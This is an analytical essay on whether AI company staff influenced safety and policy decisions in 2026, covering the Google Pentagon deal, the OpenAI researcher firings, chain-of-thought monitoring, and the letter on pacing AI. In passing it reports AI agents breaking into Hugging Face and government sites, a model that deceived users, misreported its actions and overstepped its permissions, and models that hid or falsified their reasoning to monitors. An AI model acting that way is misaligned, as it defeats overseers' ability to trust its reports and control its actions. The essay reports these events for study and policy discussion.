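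Google signed the agreement on 27 April. Turner resigned in June and published his account in July. A Google spokesperson said the company had been receptive to his ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*, which relays a Business Insider interview. This is compatible with Turner's story, since several people did receive the proposal politely. Turner acknowledges that readers can't verify his account of private conversations.

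Turner's plan depended on Dean threatening to leave, and there is no public sign that Dean made that threat, so we can't learn from the campaign whether it would have worked. Dean did leave Google in the summer to found a company, and he says that Pichai tried over several meetings to keep him and his colleagues. This suggests that Turner was right about how much Google valued Dean. No public evidence connects Dean's departure with the Pentagon deal.

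### The agreement of April 2026

Hours before Google signed the Pentagon deal, more than 600 of its employees asked Pichai to refuse it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed': Google DeepMind Scientists Revolt Over Secret Pentagon Deal*. They wanted Google to reject all classified work, arguing that classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so Google could neither see nor stop harmful uses of its models there. Turner also signed the employees' request, although he would have set a different limit.

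The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". It includes a statement that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful uses, and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, appeared to contain a guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance. He added that OpenAI had published less of its contract, so other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

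Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. It has also said it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), Turner replies that these commitments aren't binding.

The letter eventually gathered around 1,000 signatures, but one DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues had not heard of the deal, because Google never clearly announced it. When Turner wrote his essay, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, a director of Android security. Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch left DeepMind later in the year. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes Liguori's resignation over military contracts.

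Other employees turned to a union. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that 98% of the Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind who voted had backed a bid for union recognition. They wanted to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI. The result is weak evidence of opinion across DeepMind, because union members are the most likely to support the union.

### Why the two protests ended differently

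| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value | $9 million, with a $10 billion contract in prospect | Unclear for Google; $200 million for Anthropic's contract |
| Political climate | No known threat to punish Google for leaving Maven | The Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing |
| Labour market | Google worried about attracting engineers | Layoffs across the industry, but very high pay for top researchers |
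| Unity among staff | About 4,000 signatures and a dozen resignations | About 1,000 signatures and few known resignations |
| Other companies | Amazon and Microsoft also sought defence work | OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms |
| Dismissals | No mass dismissal over Maven | About 50 people fired over Nimbus two years earlier, by organisers' count |

Maven's small size does not seem to be the only reason Google gave way in 2018, since Google also gave up the chance of a contract more than 1,000 times larger. It is hard to tell how much Google sacrificed, because without the air gap it may have had little hope of winning that contract. In 2026 the value of the contract was probably not the main concern, because a company that refused could lose every customer that worked for the military.

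Donald Trump was president during both protests, but by 2026 his administration had shown that it would retaliate. Turner thinks Google was especially vulnerable because it also faced government action over its alleged monopolies. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who left Google in 2023, speculated in 2025 that the company dropped its weapons pledge because it feared ill-treatment by the administration, though he said he had no inside information.

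Laura Nolan blames layoffs and cost-cutting for employees' weaker position. This is probably true for ordinary engineers, but it is a poor explanation for the most sought-after researchers, whom Turner was trying to recruit, because their pay had risen enormously.

Layoffs can also push people to organise. Sum and colleagues interviewed 44 organisers from 28 American workplaces, including engineers, customer-support staff and delivery workers. They found that unstable jobs made organising harder, but that people also gave layoffs and firings as reasons for forming unions. The sample came largely from organisers' own networks, so it can't show how often layoffs have either effect, and it leaves out employees who were too worried about their jobs to organise.

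The share of employees who signed fell much further than the number of signatures. Google was much smaller in 2018 than in 2026, when it had nearly 195,000 employees and 1,000 signatures represented about 0.5% of staff. This may mean that fewer people objected, but it may equally mean that people were afraid to sign or didn't know there was anything to sign.

The table leaves out how easily engineers could withhold military work. In 2018 Google needed its engineers to build something new before it could win secure contracts, and nine of them could delay the work by refusing to do it. By 2026 the Pentagon wanted Gemini, a general-purpose model that Google was already selling. An engineer who objected to military use could not easily withhold work from the military alone, because the same work improved the product for everyone else.

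### Is Google's experience typical?

Project Maven is famous partly because the employees won, so it is a poor guide to how often protests succeed. The largest record of such protests is the archive kept by Collective Action in Tech, a group founded by former technology workers, union organisers and a sociologist. The group searched news databases for articles on the industry that used words such as "employee" near words such as "petition" or "strike". Boag and colleagues analysed 150 actions from the archive. They describe three successful campaigns in detail and warn that the archive relies mostly on English-language news and over-represents white-collar staff. It also misses protests that no journalist heard about, which probably include many that failed.

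The archive suggests that protest became more common. Anway, a Harvard law student, used its figures to count nearly 70 actions by American technology workers in 2021, up from one in 2012. Some of the rise may reflect greater press interest, since the archive includes only actions that newspapers reported.

Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, compiled a data set of activism by technology professionals and used regression to relate protests about a company's effect on society to later activism at the same company. They found that these protests made activism over labour issues, such as pay and conditions, more likely six months to a year later. They argue that people who protest together come to trust one another and come into conflict with management, and then start to see themselves as workers who need a union.

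An earlier version of the work, Tan (2023), in *Tech Worker Organizing*, attributed this shift to the growth of organisers' networks and skills rather than to the industry's downturn. On this account, a protest can fail to stop a contract and still leave employees better organised. The union bid at DeepMind fits this pattern. However, unusually discontented staff would tend to engage in both kinds of activism even if neither caused the other, and the time lag alone can't rule this out.

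### What the comparison can't separate

Between 2018 and 2026, the government became more threatening, many jobs became less secure, Google became stricter with protesters, and the technology became more general. Each of these changes would make a protest less likely to succeed. With only two protests to compare, we can't tell how much each change contributed, or whether one alone would have been enough.

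In 2026, Anthropic faced the same government and refused to sign, so political pressure did not make signing inevitable. But Anthropic's leaders had chosen its limits themselves, whereas Google's had removed theirs a year earlier. The difference between the two companies may have come more from their executives than from their staff. OpenAI promised changes the same year after a louder public reaction than Google faced. This suggests that publicity helps, although OpenAI had also just contradicted its own public position.

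The most useful comparison may be between two of Google's own decisions. On 11 February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after its entry had advanced. Google's official reason was a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg News, which Turner quotes, show that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Two and a half months later, under the same administration, Google signed the classified agreement. Reviewers could assess the drone contest's obvious military purpose, whereas Google may never learn what the Pentagon does with its models under the classified agreement. This suggests that Google decided differently partly because its models have so many possible uses, though leaving a contest was also much safer than defying the Pentagon over terms it was demanding from every supplier.

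## Can staff change safety decisions inside the company?

An objection to a new model often begins with a test result. The employee who ran the test reports the result to a manager or the head of a safety team, who may raise it with a review group that advises the executives. Anyone along this route can drop the objection, but usually only the executives or the board can hold back the model.

OpenAI has published part of its procedure for safety decisions. Under its April 2025 safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence about a model and advised whether its safeguards were good enough. Executives could accept or reject that advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw them. OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release. The company has since adopted new safety requirements, so the details may have changed. In October 2026, three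 dismissed researchers addressed a letter to the directors, the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee and a Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI employees can therefore take an objection to several bodies, but they can't make anyone act on it.

The procedure works best when a model has failed a test that the company already requires. It is less useful to an employee who thinks the company is developing the wrong kind of model or giving its safety teams too little computing power, because there may be no release to hold back and no agreed standard to cite.

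### Where objections get stuck

Social scientists were studying internal objections well before the disputes of 2026, mostly among people who worried about ethics in general rather than loss of control. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed "ethics owners", their term for people in Silicon Valley whose job was to handle their companies' ethical problems. They found that these people had to fit their work around the industry's existing beliefs that talented engineers can judge such questions for themselves, that technology can fix most problems, and that the market decides what a company can afford to do.

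David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people who make software and interviewed 21 for *It's about Power* (2023). Participants' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even fairly powerful engineers often could not get a concern resolved, partly because they couldn't risk their jobs and partly because of what their employers rewarded. Many had already recognised the problem, so more ethics training would not have helped them much.

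In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues studied people whom technology companies had hired to bring ethics into AI products. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and found it hard to express ethics in the numbers managers used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from colleagues they relied on. Those who raised problems took on much of the risk personally.

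In both of the 2023 studies, product managers, who set a product's priorities and coordinate the people building it, seemed to be the people engineers had to convince. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) therefore interviewed 25 and surveyed 303 people in product-management and related roles for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. The managers mostly saw themselves as upholding standards their leaders had set, with little authority to make ethical decisions of their own. Some assumed that another team had already checked for problems. One said that promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff".

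About 80% of the people Smith and colleagues surveyed had taken at least one step towards using AI responsibly, but they favoured steps they could take alone. About 47% had considered or protected data privacy, while only 14% had done adversarial testing, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Responsible practices were more common where leaders had committed to them.

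The largest reported effect is for company policies on generative AI. The odds that people did adversarial testing were about 14 times as high with a policy as without one, but the difference in how many people did it is smaller. If 5% do it without a policy, the odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.76, which means 43% would do it with a policy, between eight and nine times as many. The policy may not be the cause, however, since a careful company is more likely both to write a policy and to test its products.

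None of the older studies covered today's frontier AI companies, and the survey by Smith and colleagues included many people in manufacturing and retail. Staff at frontier companies may have more leverage than the workers in those studies had, and some executives at these companies say publicly that they share their staff's fears. But frontier companies have far more money at stake in each release. The studies are therefore more useful for learning where objections stall than for estimating how often they fail.

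Ali and colleagues' point about reorganisations also applies to Google, which decided in 2026 to move a team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into the organisation that handles its lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026) reports that the team assesses Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and relays assurances about the team's access and its ability to publish. Some people inside Google worried that the team would become less independent and less able to find dangers in new models.

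The move, planned for September, is too recent to show whether they were right. Distance from the people who build Gemini could make the assessors freer to criticise it. But they would need to hear about a new model early enough to object, and they would now work in the same organisation as people whose job is to present Google well to governments.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Safety researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models, and they compete for it with the teams that train and sell those models. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to give the team, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date".

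Later accounts often shorten this promise. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* describes it as 20% of the company's total computing power, while Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI* describes it as 20% of its computing power over four years. The wording matters for a company that is growing fast. Suppose a company has secured 100,000 chips when it makes the promise and has a million three years later. Giving the safety team 20,000 chips would keep the promise as OpenAI worded it, but those chips would then be only 2% of the total.

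People who knew the team say it did not get even the smaller amount. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying his researchers had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same month, *Fortune* cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests and that it never came close to getting 20%. Without a published figure for what the team received, outsiders can't check how far short it fell.

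In the week that Sutskever and Leike announced they were leaving, OpenAI closed the team and said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". Some members moved to other teams. Spreading safety researchers through a company can be a good idea, since they may learn about problems sooner, but here it also left no team with a claim to the 20%.

Few employees could have been better placed to get what they asked for, since one of the team's leaders was a co-founder and chief scientist and the company had publicly announced its commitment. But the executives who made the promise also controlled the chips, and nobody outside the company could check how they allocated them. Resignation made the shortfall public, but only when the team was about to disband.

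By then, eight people known for their safety concerns had recently left OpenAI, according to Transformer. Two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, had worked on the Superalignment team, and OpenAI had reportedly fired them for allegedly leaking information. The next major dispute centred on a similar accusation.

### The proposal to keep AI reasoning readable

In late 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, a type of model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. People can read these steps, called a "chain of thought", for signs that the model is misbehaving. This check is imperfect because a model can leave things out, but OpenAI's researchers relied on it when they investigated how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Some employees feared that AI companies would move to more capable designs that did more of their reasoning in a form nobody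 could read.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what they did about it and includes replies from the company. Before Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak joined OpenAI, they had led a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve this way of monitoring models. Jasmine Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so the idea already had support from some of OpenAI's own leaders.

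In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque models. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal discussion channel whose two dozen members included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that stopped people from seeing a model's reasoning. Balesni says he discussed it with a director and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

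The proposal was for an agreement between companies, which makes sense, because a company that gave up a more powerful design alone would expect a competitor to use it. But this meant Balesni needed to talk to people outside OpenAI about a subject on which the company was especially secretive.

Meanwhile, Korbak was arguing that outsiders should see more of OpenAI's records. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI, was going to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep METR from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made Korbak the main technical contact for it. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's messaging system and on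 Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

It isn't clear whether Korbak's objections widened the inquiry, but the inquiry mattered. METR's report, published in late August, revealed the scale of the attack, and Jacob Coxon has said it alarmed him shortly before he resigned from Anthropic. Whoever persuaded OpenAI to let METR investigate may therefore have influenced the wider debate more than the company's decisions.

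### Why did OpenAI dismiss three researchers?

On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but he also warned of a race towards models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI told its staff that it was investigating a leak.

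OpenAI's security team called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The researchers had set messages in some of those chats to delete automatically. A week later, around 1 October, managers called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential, and the three researchers deny sharing OpenAI's secrets with any outsider.

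Balesni and Korbak say they were given different reasons for being fired. Balesni wrote that he lost the company's trust by "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had done wrong. He points out that talking to METR was his job, and believes the real reason was that he had been raising concerns about monitoring for months.

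Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she once needed that access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She also says that in September she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately and did not share its contents. All three say OpenAI did not tell them in writing what information they had mishandled.

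OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a note that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints in full. They said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said they had championed the three and supported their work. The company told reporters that the researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved Signal, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself.

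Rob Wiblin thinks the reasons the researchers say they were given looked like pretexts, because the reasons were weak and differed from person to person even though the researchers were all dismissed at the same hour. The spokeswoman's remark about email access leaves open what OpenAI did object to, which makes Wang's case harder to understand.

Other evidence favors the company. The Information had published a story about OpenAI's closely guarded designs, which would give any company a reason to look for a leak, and investigators questioned other people too. OpenAI had let the researchers argue their case for months and had trusted Korbak with a sensitive role. It may have been unable to explain the breach without disclosing the information it wanted to protect.

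Both accounts could be partly right. An employee can break a rule while pressing for safety, and a manager may enforce the same rule more strictly against someone who has been a nuisance. The public doesn't know whether OpenAI kept other staff who had used Signal in the same way but had not pressed for outside oversight, so it can't tell whether the researchers' views played a part.

The dismissals could discourage other staff, whatever the motive was. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside groups. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear is understandable, because people who don't know what conduct got the three dismissed can't be sure of avoiding it. He wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which would also help a company prove that someone had broken them.

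After dismissing the three employees, OpenAI accepted much of what they had asked for. In their letter, they had urged the company to keep its models' behaviour open to monitoring and to keep working with outside safety researchers. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with their recommendations, and the company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. But Sam Altman had already promised on 12 September to bring in such assessors, so the letter can at most have made that commitment harder to drop.

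### Did staff stop GPT-6.1 Astra?

In the same week as the dismissals, OpenAI made a safety decision that seems to have depended directly on its researchers' work. On 28 September it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission and at times tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

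Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. These faults are especially serious because OpenAI had designed the model to do more complex work with less human help. The company shelved the launch shortly before its developer conference, where it has presented new products in the past.

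If the published explanation is right, employees influenced the decision by testing the model as part of their jobs and finding that it fell short of a standard the company already had. No available source shows that anyone petitioned against the release, threatened to resign over it or overcame resistance from executives, so GPT-6.1 Astra shouldn't be counted as a victory for staff protest. The reports also don't identify who made the final decision. OpenAI was under heavy public scrutiny after the summer's break-ins, and a deceptive agent could have embarrassed it and driven customers away, so its executives might have shelved the model for those reasons alone.

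The testers still got a better result than the Superalignment team. They could show that a particular model had failed, and the company could respond simply by not releasing it. Leike's team needed executives to keep giving it valuable resources for years. Balesni and Korbak wanted OpenAI to restrict its future research and open its records to outsiders, and no test result could settle whether it should. These are only a few cases from one company, but they suggest that staff have the most influence where the company has already agreed what counts as unsafe.

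### The chief scientist's proposal for common limits

In a November essay, Pachocki proposed that AI developers commit to common limits on their models and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports his warning that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that capabilities might then improve faster than monitoring. Altman backed him and called the essay OpenAI's most important publication in some time.

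Pachocki wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token (a word or part of a word) in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p) over the passage, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower score means better predictions. OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If OpenAI calculates the score in this standard way, that is like raising the probability of every correct token from 37% to about 45% or more.

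Such a score would let developers agree on a limit before anyone knew what a model beyond it could do. But researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's head of AI said that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Companies would presumably have to test their models on the same text in the same way for a common limit to be meaningful. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply.

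His idea resembles the proposal Balesni had circulated in August, since both called for restraint across the industry until people could monitor the models. Pachocki went further in one respect, because his limits would stop companies at a given level of capability. The staff proposal would presumably have let them keep making models more capable as long as people could read the models' reasoning.

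The dismissals can't explain why he took this position, because he had already called for coordinated limits on 6 September, in an essay titled "An Alien Mind" (Mink, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*). Balesni's posts may have influenced him, since he belonged to the channel where Balesni shared Greenblatt's draft. He may equally have reached this view from what he saw in OpenAI's models. Nobody has published evidence that distinguishes between these explanations. Supporting the limits had not yet required him or Altman to give anything up, because the limits depend on an agreement with competitors.

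### What unnamed employees said in November

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models were safe to release. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told Mills that the models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for human monitors. If this is accurate, the problem that worried the dismissed researchers had already begun to appear.

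The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third option was to keep the best models for use inside the companies. Several employees said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and those who knew what releasing the models could mean feared that the companies would put profit first.

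An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold models back "even when it costs us".

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news article, so Mills probably wasn't relying on one disgruntled team. But readers can't tell how many worked at each company, how many were employees, or how many had seen the test results themselves. Even if all of them had worked at OpenAI, they would have been fewer than 1% of its staff of about 4,500, and people who are alarmed have more reason to speak to a reporter. Mills does not publish test results that outsiders could check. Her sources may have stayed anonymous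 out of fear after the October dismissals, but employees who discuss unreleased models would normally hide their names anyway.

The article is good evidence of a serious argument inside both companies, but weaker evidence of how many people were on each side. It doesn't show that the employees were winning. Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned one concrete change, a delay in the first stage of training a recent model to allow for more security, but Mills doesn't report who asked for it.

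## Does speaking publicly change AI policy?

Employees who can't change their company's decisions may still hope to change the law. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back work between countries on tools, both technical and political, that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI doing the research that produces better AI. They feared this could speed up progress until nobody understood or controlled the results, and they thought companies and countries were under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

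Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,224 a day later, according to the AI commentator thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

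Many of the signatories ran the companies or their research. Dario Amodei signed, as did four of his Anthropic co-founders. So did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, OpenAI's chief research officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Google's head of AI safety. This makes it hard to judge employees' influence from the letter, because some of the people they might have hoped to persuade also signed it.

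Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, compared the number of signatures from each company with the number of people who list it as their employer on LinkedIn. By this measure, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. LinkedIn shows more than 10,000 OpenAI employees, but other estimates from 2026 put the number at about 4,500, so the true share there may have been nearer 8%. Most employees at these companies did not sign, though we can't tell how many refused and how many didn't see the letter in time.

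### Why so many people could sign

The signatories wanted the ability to slow down later but didn't ask anyone to slow down now, and their comments show how much disagreement this allowed. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools for slowing down should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing them voluntarily, before the government got involved.

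A letter demanding an immediate slowdown would probably have kept Gao's signature and lost Sawyer's. thezvi, who strongly supports the actual letter, thinks it asked for about as much as it could without driving signatories away. It separated preparing to act from acting, and used the word "pacing" where earlier campaigners had demanded a pause or a shutdown. It also didn't spell out the worst dangers, so people could sign without agreeing that AI might kill everyone. The best-known earlier appeal, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months, but none of the leading companies did.

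Executives also had reason to sign because the request required nothing of them immediately. It was addressed to the government and left every company free to carry on until somebody had built the tools.

Not every report kept the careful wording. Gold reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that staff had urged the government to slow AI development, a description Sawyer would not have expected. A modest request is also easier for a government to meet in name only. Officials who hold a few meetings abroad can say they support an international effort, whether or not anyone becomes able to slow AI development.

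### What happened after the letter

OpenAI and Anthropic immediately endorsed the letter. OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if progress became fast enough, and offered to help the government and other companies develop ways to do so. Anthropic said its research, published in June, had pointed to the same need. Meta declined to comment to Gold, and Google did not immediately reply, although senior people at both companies had signed the letter.

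On 12 September, days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", whose title closely echoed the letter's. He went further than the letter, writing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), an article that mocks such warnings, quotes both passages. Amodei called for coordination between companies and between countries, and committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with employee-like access to systems and staff. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

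President Trump was less receptive. Axios reported that by 14 September he had rejected new guardrails and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president.

His administration nevertheless took two steps later that month. On 25 September the White House announced a US–China "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments would discuss AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which match closely except that China's uses "AI" instead. On 29 September, six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord with Trump on internal controls and outside auditors.

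In November the talks with China became a little more specific. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share methods for pre-release testing of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI.

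Trump's remarks on that trip were mixed. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* quotes him telling the summit that the US opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports him saying afterwards that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

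### Did the letter cause any of this?

The US–China talks come closest to what the signatories asked for. Two countries can't agree to slow down together unless each can judge what the other is building, so shared testing methods might eventually help. But neither government has announced any work on tools for pacing AI research. In the same CNBC interview about Shenzhen, Bessent said the US was ahead and "must stay ahead", which reflects the competitive pressure the signatories complained about.

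The July break-in can explain most of the government's response by itself. Governments would naturally set up a channel for reporting AI incidents after AI agents had broken into another company's computers, even if no employee had signed anything. By November, as Veja notes, OpenAI's agents were also known to have got into an Australian government portal and several US government sites. American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024, two years before the letter, to discuss AI risks.

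The companies' behaviour is harder to explain this way. A company whose agents have escaped would be expected to promise better security, but it wouldn't have to accept that the whole industry might need to slow down together, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did on the day of the letter. Yet Anthropic's leaders had evidently been thinking along these lines already. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which was online by June, compared political institutions faced with AI to Treebeard, the *Lord of the Rings* character who takes a whole day to say hello. Altman also said on the day of the letter that it might be necessary to pace AI development, but he connected this with the break-in.

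The letter probably made it easier for executives to make such statements. Schulman thought its main value was creating "common knowledge", meaning that each person knows what the others think and knows that they know it too. A chief executive who talks about slowing down looks less eccentric, and less likely to lose staff, when more than a thousand people in the industry have just endorsed the idea. But the evidence that the letter changed what the US government did is weak.

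Even the companies' promises weakened slightly over the autumn. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI said the agreements met its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

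Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models could secretly act against their developers. They can see selected models, training records and monitoring systems, and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo can't publish anything based on its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This is far more access than outsiders had in July, and it may be a first step, but OpenAI still decides which models and records the assessors see.

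### How lawmakers used the warnings

Members of Congress reacted most visibly when employees spoke about extinction. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members called for urgent action after several Anthropic employees publicly supported Coxon's warning in September. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted his bipartisan bill that would require developers to build in a "kill switch". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee.

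Congress then did very little. The House had only four working days left before the election, and its Republican leaders showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent. A senior Democratic member of a House or Senate committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same member supported a special committee, saying it would save their own staff from having to learn about AI.

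The pattern was similar in November, after Axios reported that many employees thought their companies' unreleased models were unsafe. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) collected the senators' reactions. Mark Kelly said that "the people inside AI companies are sounding the alarm" and asked for safeguards and independent examiners. Sanders used the employees' fears to argue for an immediate pause. Brian Schatz said it was "absolutely indefensible" to leave the matter until the following year.

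Kelly and Sanders both cited the employees as the reason to act, but they already wanted restrictions. Kelly had introduced two bills on military AI in June, and Sanders had announced his pause bill in September. The employees' warnings seem to have given sympathetic politicians a better argument without yet winning over the people who controlled Congress.

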